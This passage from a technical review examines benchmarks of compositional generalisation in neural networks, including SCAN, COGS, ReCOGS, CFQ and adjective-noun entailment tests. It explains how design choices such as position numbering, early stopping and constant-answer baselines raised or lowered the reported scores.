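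This is better evidence than a single low score because accuracy falls as one property of the test increases. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name. Many wrong answers were therefore partly right, but Keysers and colleagues counted them as complete failures.

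### New words and new structures in COGS

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) separated two kinds of novelty that the other tests tend to mix. The networks it tested translated English sentences into logical forms, which are formal expressions of the sentences' meanings. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x1) AND smile.agent(x2, x1), which means that x1 is a cat and x1 is the one who smiles in the event x2. The numbers come from the words' positions in the sentence.

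Of the 21 types of test sentence, 18 require lexical generalisation, or putting a known word into a familiar structure. For example, "hedgehog" might appear in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the networks then have to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Some test sentences put the word in an embedded clause, as Hadley's strong systematicity requires.

The other three types require structural generalisation, because the sentence structures they test never appear in training. In one of them, phrases like "on the plate" follow only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but follow subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two use deeper nesting, with at most two levels in training and three to twelve in the test.

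All of the networks scored at least 96% on new sentences like those in training. On the 21 new types, a transformer averaged 35% and two recurrent networks averaged 32% and 16%. The transformer averaged about 41% on lexical generalisation. Its scores there ranged from 99% at turning active verbs into passives to 0% at using a name as a subject after seeing the name only by itself. It scored about 0% on all three structural types.

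More training examples widened this gap. Kim and Linzen had given the networks one example of each withheld word. When they gave 100, the transformer's average on lexical generalisation rose to about 73%, but the structural scores stayed at zero. A transformer with about five times as many parameters did no better overall. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) offers a reason for the contrast, pointing out that lexical generalisation in COGS amounts to filling in a fixed template, which a network can do without knowing how to build a new structure.

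Linguists excuse people's failures on deeply nested sentences because human memory is limited. Kim and Linzen argue that networks shouldn't get the same allowance on the nesting test, because they don't have the same memory limits. But the networks have limits of their own. In about 90% of their errors on nested sentences, they ended the logical form too early, much as the SCAN networks had done. Even so, they failed on sentences with three to five levels of nesting, which people can understand.

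Kim and Linzen counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected logical form exactly. For "Paula packed", one transformer's answer was marked wrong only because it lacked the final bracket. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the logical forms strongly affected COGS scores.

The table compares results from the four tests. The SCAN results are for the best recurrent network in each case, and the others are for the standard transformer.

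| Test | Score on examples like those in training | What was new in the harder test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 99.8% | Longer outputs | 20.8% |
| SCAN | 99.8% | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |
| PCFG SET | 92% | Pairs of functions | 72% |
| PCFG SET | 92% | More functions | 50% |
| CFQ | 98.5% | Many combinations of rules | 17.9% |
| COGS | 96% | Known words in familiar structures | 41% on average |
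| COGS | 96% | Structures | About 0% |

All of these networks started from random weights and learned only the task they were tested on. Their scores therefore show what the architectures learned from small, artificial data sets, and are weak evidence about a model already trained on trillions of words.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots on tasks that require many steps, including multiplication and a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and, for example, which pet each person owns.

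They described each problem by its computation graph, in which every point is a value and every arrow leads from a value to a result that depends on it. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, then write 3 and carry 6. Next we multiply 7 by 4 to get 28 and add the 6 to get 34. Putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The depth of a problem is the length of the longest chain of arrows in its graph, and multiplying larger numbers gives deeper and wider graphs.

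GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy on all the tasks fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step.

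Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models solve such problems by matching parts of the computation graph to parts they have memorised. Their evidence was that the partial computations needed for a new problem had usually occurred more often in GPT-3's training data when it got the problem right than when it got it wrong. This is a correlation, and a model that had learned the procedure would probably also be more reliable at the steps it had practised most.

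The written steps are stronger evidence of shortcuts. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the working, so it must have got those answers some other way. Multiplication offers shortcuts. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Other errors are harder to interpret. Models more often made a correct calculation from a wrong earlier value than a wrong calculation from correct values. Dziri and colleagues take this to mean that the models had memorised single steps but couldn't combine them. However, someone who knows the method and makes an early slip will also carry the mistake through to the end.

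They also argue mathematically that a model will almost certainly fail on long enough problems. If each step is correct with probability 1 − ε, errors are independent and a wrong step never leads to a right answer, then the probability of a right answer after n steps is (1 − ε)^n. A model that is 99% accurate at each step would get 10 steps right about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. The argument applies to any system that sometimes makes mistakes and doesn't correct them, including a person, so falling accuracy on longer problems doesn't by itself show that a system lacks the procedure.

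Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 and suggested that transformers might be inherently limited at such tasks. Those models' failures do not show what current models can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

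### How much data it takes to learn a composition

A network could also eventually learn a composition with no benefit from having learned its parts. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by counting the training examples needed. If a network reuses what it has learned, learning to combine several subtasks should take fewer examples than learning all of those subtasks.

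In one of their tasks, the solver follows a trail through a list of words. From a word that ends in "fq", for example, it jumps to the word that begins with "fq". At each stop, it writes down the word to the right. The subtasks covered each part separately, and included copying a list, copying it backwards and following a trail without writing down the words to the right.

Thomm and colleagues trained LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on the subtasks and the full task together. The networks mastered every subtask, but they needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as for all the subtasks combined. A network trained on the full task alone needed about as many, so the subtasks had hardly helped. Three other tasks, including multiplication, also took more data than their subtasks combined. By contrast, a simple search program given the subtasks as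 ready-made steps learned the trail task from a single example.

After Thomm and colleagues trained a network on the full trail task, it learned one of the subtasks more easily than a new network did, although it still needed at least 25,000 examples. They suggest that the network's solution may have been partly compositional even though the way it learned was not. Measuring only how slowly it learned the full task would not have revealed this.

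Their results for pretrained models are less informative. GPT-4 and Gemini were unreliable on the same tasks when given only instructions and a few worked examples. We can't tell from this whether the models couldn't do the individual steps, couldn't combine them or misunderstood the instructions. In later work on two-hop questions, which require a model to chain two facts, researchers first check that the model knows each fact separately.

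### Training a network to compose

Training aimed at compositional generalisation might produce it even if ordinary training doesn't. Lake and Baroni (2023) tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* by training a transformer on the small artificial languages mentioned earlier. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn.

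Each training item includes some translated examples from one language and a query to translate. For example, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "kiki" a green disc. If "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" means three blue ones, then "kiki blicket" should mean three green discs. The network has seen "kiki" only by itself, so this is the same problem as "jump" in SCAN. But the words' meanings change from one item to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The network has to work them out from the examples in each item, without changing its weights.

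Russin and colleagues distinguish two levels of generalisation. The network handles a combination it hasn't seen within each item, but across items it is only doing more of what it was trained to do, because every item poses the same kind of problem. One could object that human compositionality isn't limited to familiar kinds of problem, but Russin and colleagues reply that people may have acquired their ability in a similar way, through long experience of problems that reward it.

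Lake and Baroni compared the network with people who had no comparable training on the task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the best version of the network had also trained on people's answers to such problems. This makes its resemblance to people less surprising.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 languages used to check the network had a set of rules that had already occurred in training, apart from the choice of words and colours. The network could therefore have memorised sets of rules and only worked out which word went with which rule. In its three worst languages, it got between 41% and 54% of the queries right. In one of them, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice", apparently because the only example of "twice" also contained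 "thrice".

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original rules and generated 100 new queries. They tested the network on each query with every assignment of words to colours. The assignment shouldn't matter if the network has learned the rules. The network got 51 queries right and 25 wrong regardless of the assignment. For the other 24, the result depended on the assignment. On one query, its accuracy was 62% when green was the colour shown only by itself, but 16% when yellow was. It could also answer one query correctly and fail on another that differed by a single word.

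They also changed the rules. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word for repeating something three times, but not one for repeating it nine times or just once. It also failed when the correct answer was among its examples and it only had to copy it. It apparently couldn't produce outputs of those lengths for such queries at all, so we can't tell from this test whether it had worked out the rule.

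In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that gave exactly four discs. The networks couldn't reliably learn such rules afterwards, even though they had been trained on both shorter and longer ones. Together with the 25 queries that always failed, this is good evidence that the method doesn't produce a general ability to apply rules. It is weaker evidence that the networks differ from people, because nobody has given people the same queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better.

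### Why pretrained models are hard to test

These tests depend on controlling what a network is trained on, which makes them hard to apply to current language models. Lake and Baroni knew that "jump twice" was new to their network because they had chosen every command in its training set. Current models are trained on much of the internet, where "jump" appears in many sentences. Their training data may also include the tests themselves, since the SCAN and COGS data have been publicly available online for years.

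A score of 100% on SCAN wouldn't show that a current model had overcome the problem that held the 2017 networks to 1.2%, because that problem wouldn't arise for it. Keysers and colleagues were worried about a much smaller leak. They advised against even adjusting a network's settings on examples like those in the test, because this would give away information about which combinations to expect.

A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing the training data, because we can't tell whether the model failed on a new combination or on one it had often seen. A model that fails on a new combination might lack the rule. Prior exposure normally helps, so failure on a combination the model had often seen is more likely to have another cause, such as an unfamiliar output format.

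One partial solution is to use invented words. GPT-4 was 58% accurate on Lake and Baroni's artificial languages, according to their supplementary materials, and it can't have learned what "blicket" would mean before the test. But its training data could have included the same rules in other forms, since repeating and reversing lists are common programming exercises. Invented words make a test's vocabulary new but not necessarily its structures, and the COGS results suggest that new structures are the harder part.

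*Compositional-ARC* (2025) tests compositional generalisation with abstract spatial puzzles instead of words. It describes large language models as still struggling with systematic generalisation, but some of the evidence it cites is the 2023 work on multiplication and logic puzzles, which is too old to show what the models of 2026 can do.

The other solution is to train a model from scratch on text that the experimenters control. This restores the logic of the original tests but limits them to smaller models. The main COGS transformer had 9.5 million parameters and the larger networks of Thomm and colleagues had 150 million, so a failure at that size might not carry over to much larger models.

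## How much did the design of the tests lower the scores?

Changing only the required answer format or the training time has raised several of these low scores by tens of percentage points. Researchers have studied COGS most closely, especially sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where a phrase modifies the subject. In the training sentences, such phrases modify only objects.

### Numbering words by position

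The position numbers in COGS logical forms start from zero. The table shows two examples, without the symbol for "the". The label "theme" marks the thing affected, and "nmod.on" means that the first thing is on the second.

| Sentence | Used in | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| "Emma ate the cake on the table" | Training | cake(x3); table(x6); eat.agent(x1, Emma) AND eat.theme(x1, x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3, x6) |
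| "The cake on the table burned" | Test | cake(x1); table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1) |

In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts point out that these numbers are arbitrary labels. Changing every 3 in the first logical form to 8 doesn't change its meaning, but COGS counts the new version as wrong.

The numbering also creates patterns unrelated to meaning. In training, a modified noun never has a number below 3, because a subject, a verb and an article come before it. The "nmod" term also never comes directly after the semicolon, because the terms follow the order of the words. The test sentence breaks both patterns. A correct answer has to put the "nmod" term first, but none of the answers that Wu and colleagues examined from a network trained on COGS did so.

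Results for T5, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, support this explanation. After further training on COGS, T5 scored 97% on lexical generalisation but 0% on modified subjects. Its pretraining text must have included many English sentences with modified subjects, so the structure was not new to it. However, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained models handled these sentences without difficulty. A pretrained model's performance on modified subjects therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

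### Redundant symbols and long sentences

Wu and colleagues' smallest change was to delete symbols that carry no information. COGS writes x3 as three tokens, "x", "_" and "3", and the first two are always the same. Without those two, their transformer's score rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences such as "James rolled Paula", where the object is a name that appeared only by itself in training.

They attribute this to the network having learned which tokens tend to follow a comma. In the training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, and the most common name, "Emma", only 4,279 times. After writing a comma, the network is therefore strongly biased towards "x", even when the right answer is "Paula". But this explanation is incomplete. Deleting the brackets as well gave a lower score, 71.2%, and a recurrent network did not improve on these sentences when the two symbols were removed. The change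 also made no significant difference to structural generalisation.

A different problem affects sentences with deep nesting, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted". The test sentences are nested more deeply than any in training, which also makes them longer, so their logical forms need higher numbers. If the highest number in training is 47, the network's vector for the token "48" is still random after training. When the network fails on these sentences, we therefore can't tell whether the nesting or the unfamiliar numbers caused the failure.

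Wu and colleagues separated the effect of length and word numbering from that of nesting by joining existing training examples into longer ones and renumbering the words. The training data then included longer sequences and higher word numbers, but no deeper nesting. Adding up to 3,072 such examples raised scores on nested sentences from close to zero to well above the best published results.

In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, Bruns (2025) retrained the transformer on a revised data set that includes these long examples along with other changes. The retrained transformer got 40% right on sentences with deeply nested phrases and 52% on those with deeply nested clauses. The near-zero scores were thus largely due to length, but the transformer still didn't handle nesting reliably.

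### Modified subjects

Wu and colleagues wanted the network to see modified nouns with low position numbers in training, but never as subjects. They moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", where "box" is word 1 but "Emma" is still the subject. Doing this to 5% of the training sentences with modified nouns raised the transformer's score on modified subjects from 0% to 18.6%. Adding the filler word "um" to some sentences, which shifts the position numbers of the words after it, brought the score to 20.5%.

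This is good evidence that the numbering lowered the score, because the training set still had no modified subjects. But it may overstate the effect of the numbering, because a phrase moved to the front stands where a subject usually does, and its logical form looks much like the one the test requires. About 80% of the answers were also still wrong after the numbers had become familiar.

A third change had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues added participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects. The score was 24.7% when these phrases had their own symbol in the logical form, and 82.7% when they shared the symbol "nmod" with phrases like "on the table".

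The 82.7% score on this version, which Wu and colleagues labelled "easy", is weak evidence of structural generalisation, because the added sentences supply the missing structure. Moisio and colleagues point out that "painting" in effect becomes another preposition when it is given the same symbol as "on". The network has then already seen modified subjects, so it needs only lexical generalisation to accept "on" where it has seen "painting".

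The 24.7% is more interesting, since the phrases had their own symbol. If the phrases helped by making low numbers familiar, putting them only in subjects should have worked just as well, because the low numbers occur there. Moisio and colleagues tried this with participial phrases. Their transformer scored 32.0% with the phrases in both positions but 0.2% with them only in subjects, a difference the numbering can't explain.

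They suggest that the network has to learn that different kinds of noun phrase are interchangeable. If "a dog eating a bone" and "a cat on a mat" both occur as objects, and the first also occurs as a subject, it is reasonable to expect the second as a subject too. If they are right, adding more kinds of noun phrase should help further. They tested this with a slightly different logical form and ignored the order of its terms when marking answers. Each row of the table includes the additions above it.

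| Added to training | Example | Score on modified subjects |
|---|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | "a cat on a mat" as object | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | "a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% |
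| Verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the increase, because the first row already has 60% more sentences than the original training set. Adding verb tenses, which brings variety but no new kinds of noun phrase, made little difference, as the hypothesis predicts. Scores in the middle rows varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 percentage points, so the size of each step is uncertain.

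None of these training sets had a phrase like "on a mat" in a subject, and none used the symbol for such a phrase to mark other phrases. The networks learned that subjects can have other kinds of modifier, but they still had to extend this to a new kind. This is better evidence than the 82.7% score for the claim that a small transformer can generalise structurally if its training language is varied enough.

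In a modified version of SCAN, Moisio and colleagues compared accuracy on new words with accuracy on new structures. Accuracy was 0–3% when training contained few other examples of the same category, and 60–90% when it contained many. The pattern was similar for words and structures. COGS has about 400 nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase, which may explain much of the gap between its lexical and structural scores.

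The experiment also shows that higher compound divergence doesn't always make a test harder. Adding variety to the SCAN training sets increased their divergence from the test set, yet accuracy rose. Keysers and colleagues' result still stands, because they had increased divergence by giving networks more unfamiliar combinations.

On SLOG, a successor to COGS that focuses on structural generalisation, changes to the training language and the logical forms raised the average score from 27.7% to 47.7%. But adding more kinds of noun phrase barely helped with subjects modified by relative clauses, where the score rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

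### What the revised benchmark found

Wu and colleagues used their results to build a revised benchmark, also called ReCOGS. They deleted the redundant symbols and added the longer examples, the phrases moved to the front and the filler words. They also replaced the position numbers with random ones, used consistently within each logical form. An answer counts as correct if it matches the expected one after renumbering, regardless of the order of its terms. For example, "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" doesn't, because "table" and "sturdy" no longer refer to the same thing.

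The benchmark is still hard. On modified subjects, the transformer averaged 4.5% and the recurrent network 13.4%. Both scored significantly higher overall with the old position numbers, and Bruns measured 19.7% for the transformer on modified subjects in that version. The old numbering therefore also made some items easier. If "cake" is always x3 when it is the third word after "Emma", the network can work out its number from the position. With random numbers, it has to keep track of which number it has given to which thing.

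A new format can also make a test easier by dropping part of the meaning. One earlier proposal removed the numbers from COGS, and networks scored much better. But according to *ReCOGS*, that format represents "A zebra needs to walk" as meaning that a zebra needs some zebra, possibly a different one, to walk. High scores in that format are partly misleading, because the test should also measure whether networks keep track of who is who.

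Even the fairer 4.5% doesn't show that transformers can't do the task. Bruns wrote a program by hand in a language whose programs can be converted into a transformer's weights. With the old position numbers, the program scored 92% on modified subjects and 100% on every other type of test sentence, so the trained transformers failed to learn a solution that their architecture allows. The program uses 19 flat sentence patterns and a few extra rules, and never builds a tree of phrases within phrases. A high score on this benchmark therefore wouldn't show that a network represents sentences as trees.

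The program needed a special rule to ignore nouns that follow a preposition when looking for a verb's subject. Without this rule, it would pick the noun nearest the verb. Bruns predicted that trained transformers would make the same mistake. To check, Bruns took sentences whose subject does the action and looked at the answers that contained a single error. In 765 of these answers, the error was about who did the action, and 740 of them gave the noun nearest the verb, as if "The cat on the mat slept" meant that the mat slept.

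Bruns also predicted trouble with a structure outside the subject, as in "Emma gave the dog on the mat a cake", and the transformers averaged only 13% on it. The networks had learned a rule that picks the wrong noun when another noun comes between a subject and its verb, which explains these errors more specifically than a general failure to compose.

### Stopping the training too early

The original COGS scores were also low because the networks hadn't finished learning. Kim and Linzen used early stopping, a common practice that ends training when performance on ordinary held-out examples no longer improves. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned this off in the original code, and the transformer's average on the generalisation test rose from 35% to 65%. They then raised it to 81% by changing other settings, such as how strongly position information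 affects each word's vector.

Scores on ordinary held-out sentences were nearly 100% early in training, so they couldn't show that generalisation was still improving. Three ways of scaling the vectors gave held-out scores that rounded to 100%, but their generalisation scores ranged from 62% to 80%. The original result also depended on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 reduced the score to 2.5%.

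Loss can also be a misleading measure of progress. It depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer. On COGS, loss on the generalisation test rose even as accuracy improved, because the network gave even less probability to the right answers for the sentences it still got wrong. An experimenter who stopped training when the loss began to rise would have stopped too soon.

Training for longer also helped on PCFG SET. The transformer's score rose from 72% to 87% on new pairs of functions and from 50% to 65% on longer sequences of functions. On the maximum-divergence splits of CFQ, however, none of the changes helped much, and the average stayed at about 20%. Those failures had some other cause, so CFQ is better evidence of a real weakness.

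Csordás and colleagues looked at the generalisation test while choosing their settings, because COGS has no separate development set of such sentences. The 81% may therefore be somewhat inflated. The 65% is less open to this objection, since it needed only one change to the original procedure.

The 81% also includes a complete failure on new structures. *ReCOGS* breaks it down into an average of 95% on the 18 lexical types of generalisation and 0% on all three structural types. A network could therefore reach almost 86% without getting a single new structure right. Better training corrected a serious underestimate of lexical generalisation, but had no effect on the structural scores.

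### Learning when to stop writing

SCAN's length test has a related problem. A network ends its answer by producing an end-of-sequence symbol. Because no training answer has more than 22 actions, the network can learn to produce the symbol by about the 22nd action instead of after carrying out the whole command.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained some networks with the end symbol and some without it, and gave all of them the correct length of each answer. The networks trained without it did much better on long sequences, and on a task of closing brackets they did well at ten times the training length. Learning when to stop had affected earlier steps too. In the networks trained with the end symbol, the internal states were organised by position in the sequence, although the task didn't require it, or became stuck once the end symbol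 was the most likely next token.

Csordás and colleagues traced the problem in transformers to how they represent position. A standard transformer uses absolute positions, adding one vector to the first token, another to the second and so on. If the training sequences ended at position 22, the model hasn't been trained on position 30. Relative position encoding instead uses the distance between two tokens, so "two tokens back" means the same thing at position 30 as at position 10.

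The table shows median scores for different limits on the length of training answers. A universal transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation learned in one layer is available in all of them. The networks in the last row had different settings and were given the correct length, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Network | At most 22 actions | At most 26 | At most 27 | At most 40 |
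|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, absolute positions | 0% | 29% | 30% | 0% |
| Standard transformer, relative positions | 20% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Universal transformer, relative positions | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No end symbol, told the length (Newman and colleagues) | 58% | 82% | 88% | 100% |

The last column most clearly isolates the stopping problem. Even when trained on answers of up to 40 actions, the standard transformer with absolute positions got none of the longer commands right, while the same design with relative positions got all of them right. The first network's failure is almost no evidence about whether it could learn what the commands meant.

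The first column still shows a difficulty with composition. "Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, so a training limit of 22 actions excludes this use of "around" with "thrice". About 80% of the test commands need a combination that the limit excludes, and both networks with relative positions scored 20%, as we would expect if they solved only the rest. The 58% in the last row suggests that networks can handle some of the missing combinations when given the length of the answer, though that is a considerable hint.

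### Passing SCAN without structure

Design faults can also make scores too high. Bastings and colleagues noticed that a network can translate most SCAN commands phrase by phrase, without keeping track of its earlier output. To test this, they removed the connection that feeds a recurrent network's previous action back into it. The network still scored 100% on a random split of SCAN.

They then reversed the task, so that the network had to turn actions back into a command. To do this, it has to keep track of the words it has already written. For example, "walk and run" and "run after walk" produce the same actions, so once the network has written "walk", it has to continue with "and". On a random split of the reversed task, the intact network scored 99.8% and the cut network scored 51.2%.

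On SCAN's "turn left" test, the cut network, the weaker of the two, scored 90.8%, while the intact network scored 59.1%. On the reversed version, the cut network scored 16.9% and the intact one 55.9%. A score of about 90% on that part of SCAN is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to compose in a way that would help on other tasks.

The same experiments make the famous failure on "jump" look less severe. Lake and Baroni's network got nearly 90% of the other combined "jump" commands right only after training on 32 of them. A network with attention, which lets it look back at particular words of the command, reached 88% with eight and 58% with one. On the reversed task, however, accuracy was 5.5% with one example and 42% with 32. Moisio and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Patel and colleagues, transformers scored almost perfectly on the "jump" test once training included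 many more verbs.

Vegner and colleagues conclude that success or failure on COGS is weak evidence about a model's capacity for systematic representation, and they have similar doubts about inferring representations from SCAN scores. They are right when the original scores are considered alone. Controlled comparisons are more informative, because if changing one feature of a test changes the score, we learn something about what the network was relying on.

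### Do the training data determine the rule?

Even with better numbering and longer training, the training data may not determine which rule the network is supposed to learn. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal standard of fairness based on a simple hypothetical learner. This learner knows how each example breaks down into parts, sees the correct value at every step, and memorises what each operation does to each input. A training set is fair if the learner can then solve the whole task.

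They illustrate this with logical sentences of the form "if P then Q", where P is true or false and Q is a true or false value that may be negated. There are eight sentences, and four are enough for a fair training set:

- if true then false
- if true then not false
- if false then not true
- if false then true

Together these examples show "not" applied to both values and "if" applied to all four combinations of values, since "not false" counts as true and "not true" as false. The learner can then work out "if true then not true", which it has never seen, by looking up "not true", getting false, and then looking up "if true then false". But if training never showed "if" with two false values, the data would fit two different operations, one that makes such a sentence true and one that makes it false, so no learner could tell which was intended.

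By this standard, the test of modified subjects is unfair, because the training data never includes a phrase like "the cake on the table" as a subject. A learner might reasonably infer that such phrases occur only as objects. *ReCOGS* notes that many languages treat subjects and objects differently. English does so with pronouns, and a learner who heard "him" only as an object would be right to conclude that it can't be a subject.

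The transformers' most common mistake, taking the nearest noun before a verb as its subject, is also consistent with their training data. In the original COGS training sentences, no other noun comes between a subject and its verb, so this rule works as well as the correct one. The two rules give different results only on sentences like those in the test.

Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict to be a requirement, because under it we could never expect structural generalisation from a network. People can understand a sentence even when its subject is long and has an unfamiliar structure. In their example, the subject of "impressed Noah" is a 32-word phrase about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and fell asleep in her burrow. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues call the standard a minimal requirement but define it as a property sufficient for fairness, so a test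 could fail to meet it and still be fair.

A useful test can require more than a learner could do by memorising. But the comparison with people is not quite fair to the networks, since readers of the hedgehog sentence have spent years with a language full of different noun phrases, while a network trained only on COGS has seen very few kinds. The network's failure shows which rule it tends to learn when the data fit several, which matters if we want networks to learn as people do. It doesn't show that the network couldn't learn the intended rule from better data.

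Networks can still fail to generalise when their training data are fair, however. Geiger and colleagues built data sets that met their standard of fairness for a task in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some", "no" and "not". Standard recurrent and tree-shaped networks still failed to generalise as required. Only networks designed to process the two sentences together, phrase by phrase, did well, and even they made mistakes. Missing information can't explain those failures, but the networks dated from 2019 and had to learn everything from the training set.

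## Do the internal states of language models carry compositional structure?

Changing a test can show that its scores were too low, but researchers have to look at a network's internal states to find out what it represents. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared the answers and internal states of twelve language models. They concluded that the models consistently represent how adjectives and nouns combine, but that their answers often don't reflect this.

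### Three tasks with adjectives and nouns

The tasks depend on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

In AddOne, a model compares two sentences that differ by one adjective. In an example from Dhar and colleagues, "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record". But "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't entail "The thief was arrested", because the police may have the wrong person.

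PLANE is a data set from Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*. It covers three kinds of adjective, which behave differently when a broader category replaces the noun:

| Phrase | Is it the noun? | Is it the broader category? | Does the adjective carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red car" | A car: yes | A vehicle: yes | A red vehicle: yes |
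| "small elephant" | An elephant: yes | An animal: yes | A small animal: no |
| "fake gun" | A gun: no | A weapon: no | A fake weapon: yes |

Dhar and colleagues made the third data set, COMPCOMB, by hand. Each of its 45 items has three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to identify "trenchcoat" as closer in meaning to "coat", since a turncoat is a traitor.

They tested a base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a larger model from each of four families: Llama 2, Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. These models have 2 to 14 billion parameters and were released in 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

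The table shows weighted F1 for AddOne and PLANE and accuracy for COMPCOMB, all in per cent. Each F1 figure averages the scores from two methods, asking the model a multiple-choice question and comparing the probabilities it gives to two possible completions, one for each answer.

| Model | AddOne | PLANE | COMPCOMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 78.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2, instruction-tuned | 18.0 | 33.7 | 72.6 |
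| Llama 2, larger | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| Code Llama, base | 78.5 | 33.3 | 95.6 |
| Code Llama, instruction-tuned | 75.4 | 42.7 | 71.1 |
| Code Llama, larger | 54.9 | 33.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base | 77.6 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, instruction-tuned | 20.9 | 34.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, larger | 12.6 | 38.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 2, base | 78.5 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | 29.6 | 33.3 | 73.3 |
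| Gemma 2, larger | 59.8 | 36.8 | 45.2 |

Dhar and colleagues point out that neither instruction tuning nor a larger model reliably helped, and that both often lowered scores on AddOne and COMPCOMB.

### Scores that a constant answer would get

Several of these numbers are what a model would score by giving the same answer to every question. To see why, we need the definition of weighted F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of items with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

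F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is.

Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and a model always outputs "yes". Its precision for "yes" is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for "yes" is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. It never outputs "no", so its F1 for "no" is 0. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.333, or 33.3%.

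Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, almost certainly because each gave the same answer to every item. Bertolini and colleagues balanced the two labels in the training and test sets they made from PLANE, and the set sizes that Dhar and colleagues report match the version published on Hugging Face as *PLANE Out-of-Distribution Sets*. Random guessing would score about 50, higher than any of the twelve models.

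In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues report that 85.27% of AddOne's test items (330 of 387) have the label "not entailed". A model that always gives this answer has a precision of 0.8527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for that label is 0.9205. Its weighted F1 is 0.8527 × 0.9205 = 0.7849, or 78.49%. The best score in the AddOne column is also 78.49, shared by three models, so no model scored higher than one that always answers "not entailed".

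A model that gives the same answer to every question isn't responding to differences between the phrases, so its score doesn't show whether it could combine them. This can easily happen when a test compares the probabilities of two completions, because one may be shorter or more common and therefore more probable whatever the question is. Bertolini and colleagues found a similar bias in older models. When two solved examples in the prompt had the same label, the models tended to repeat it.

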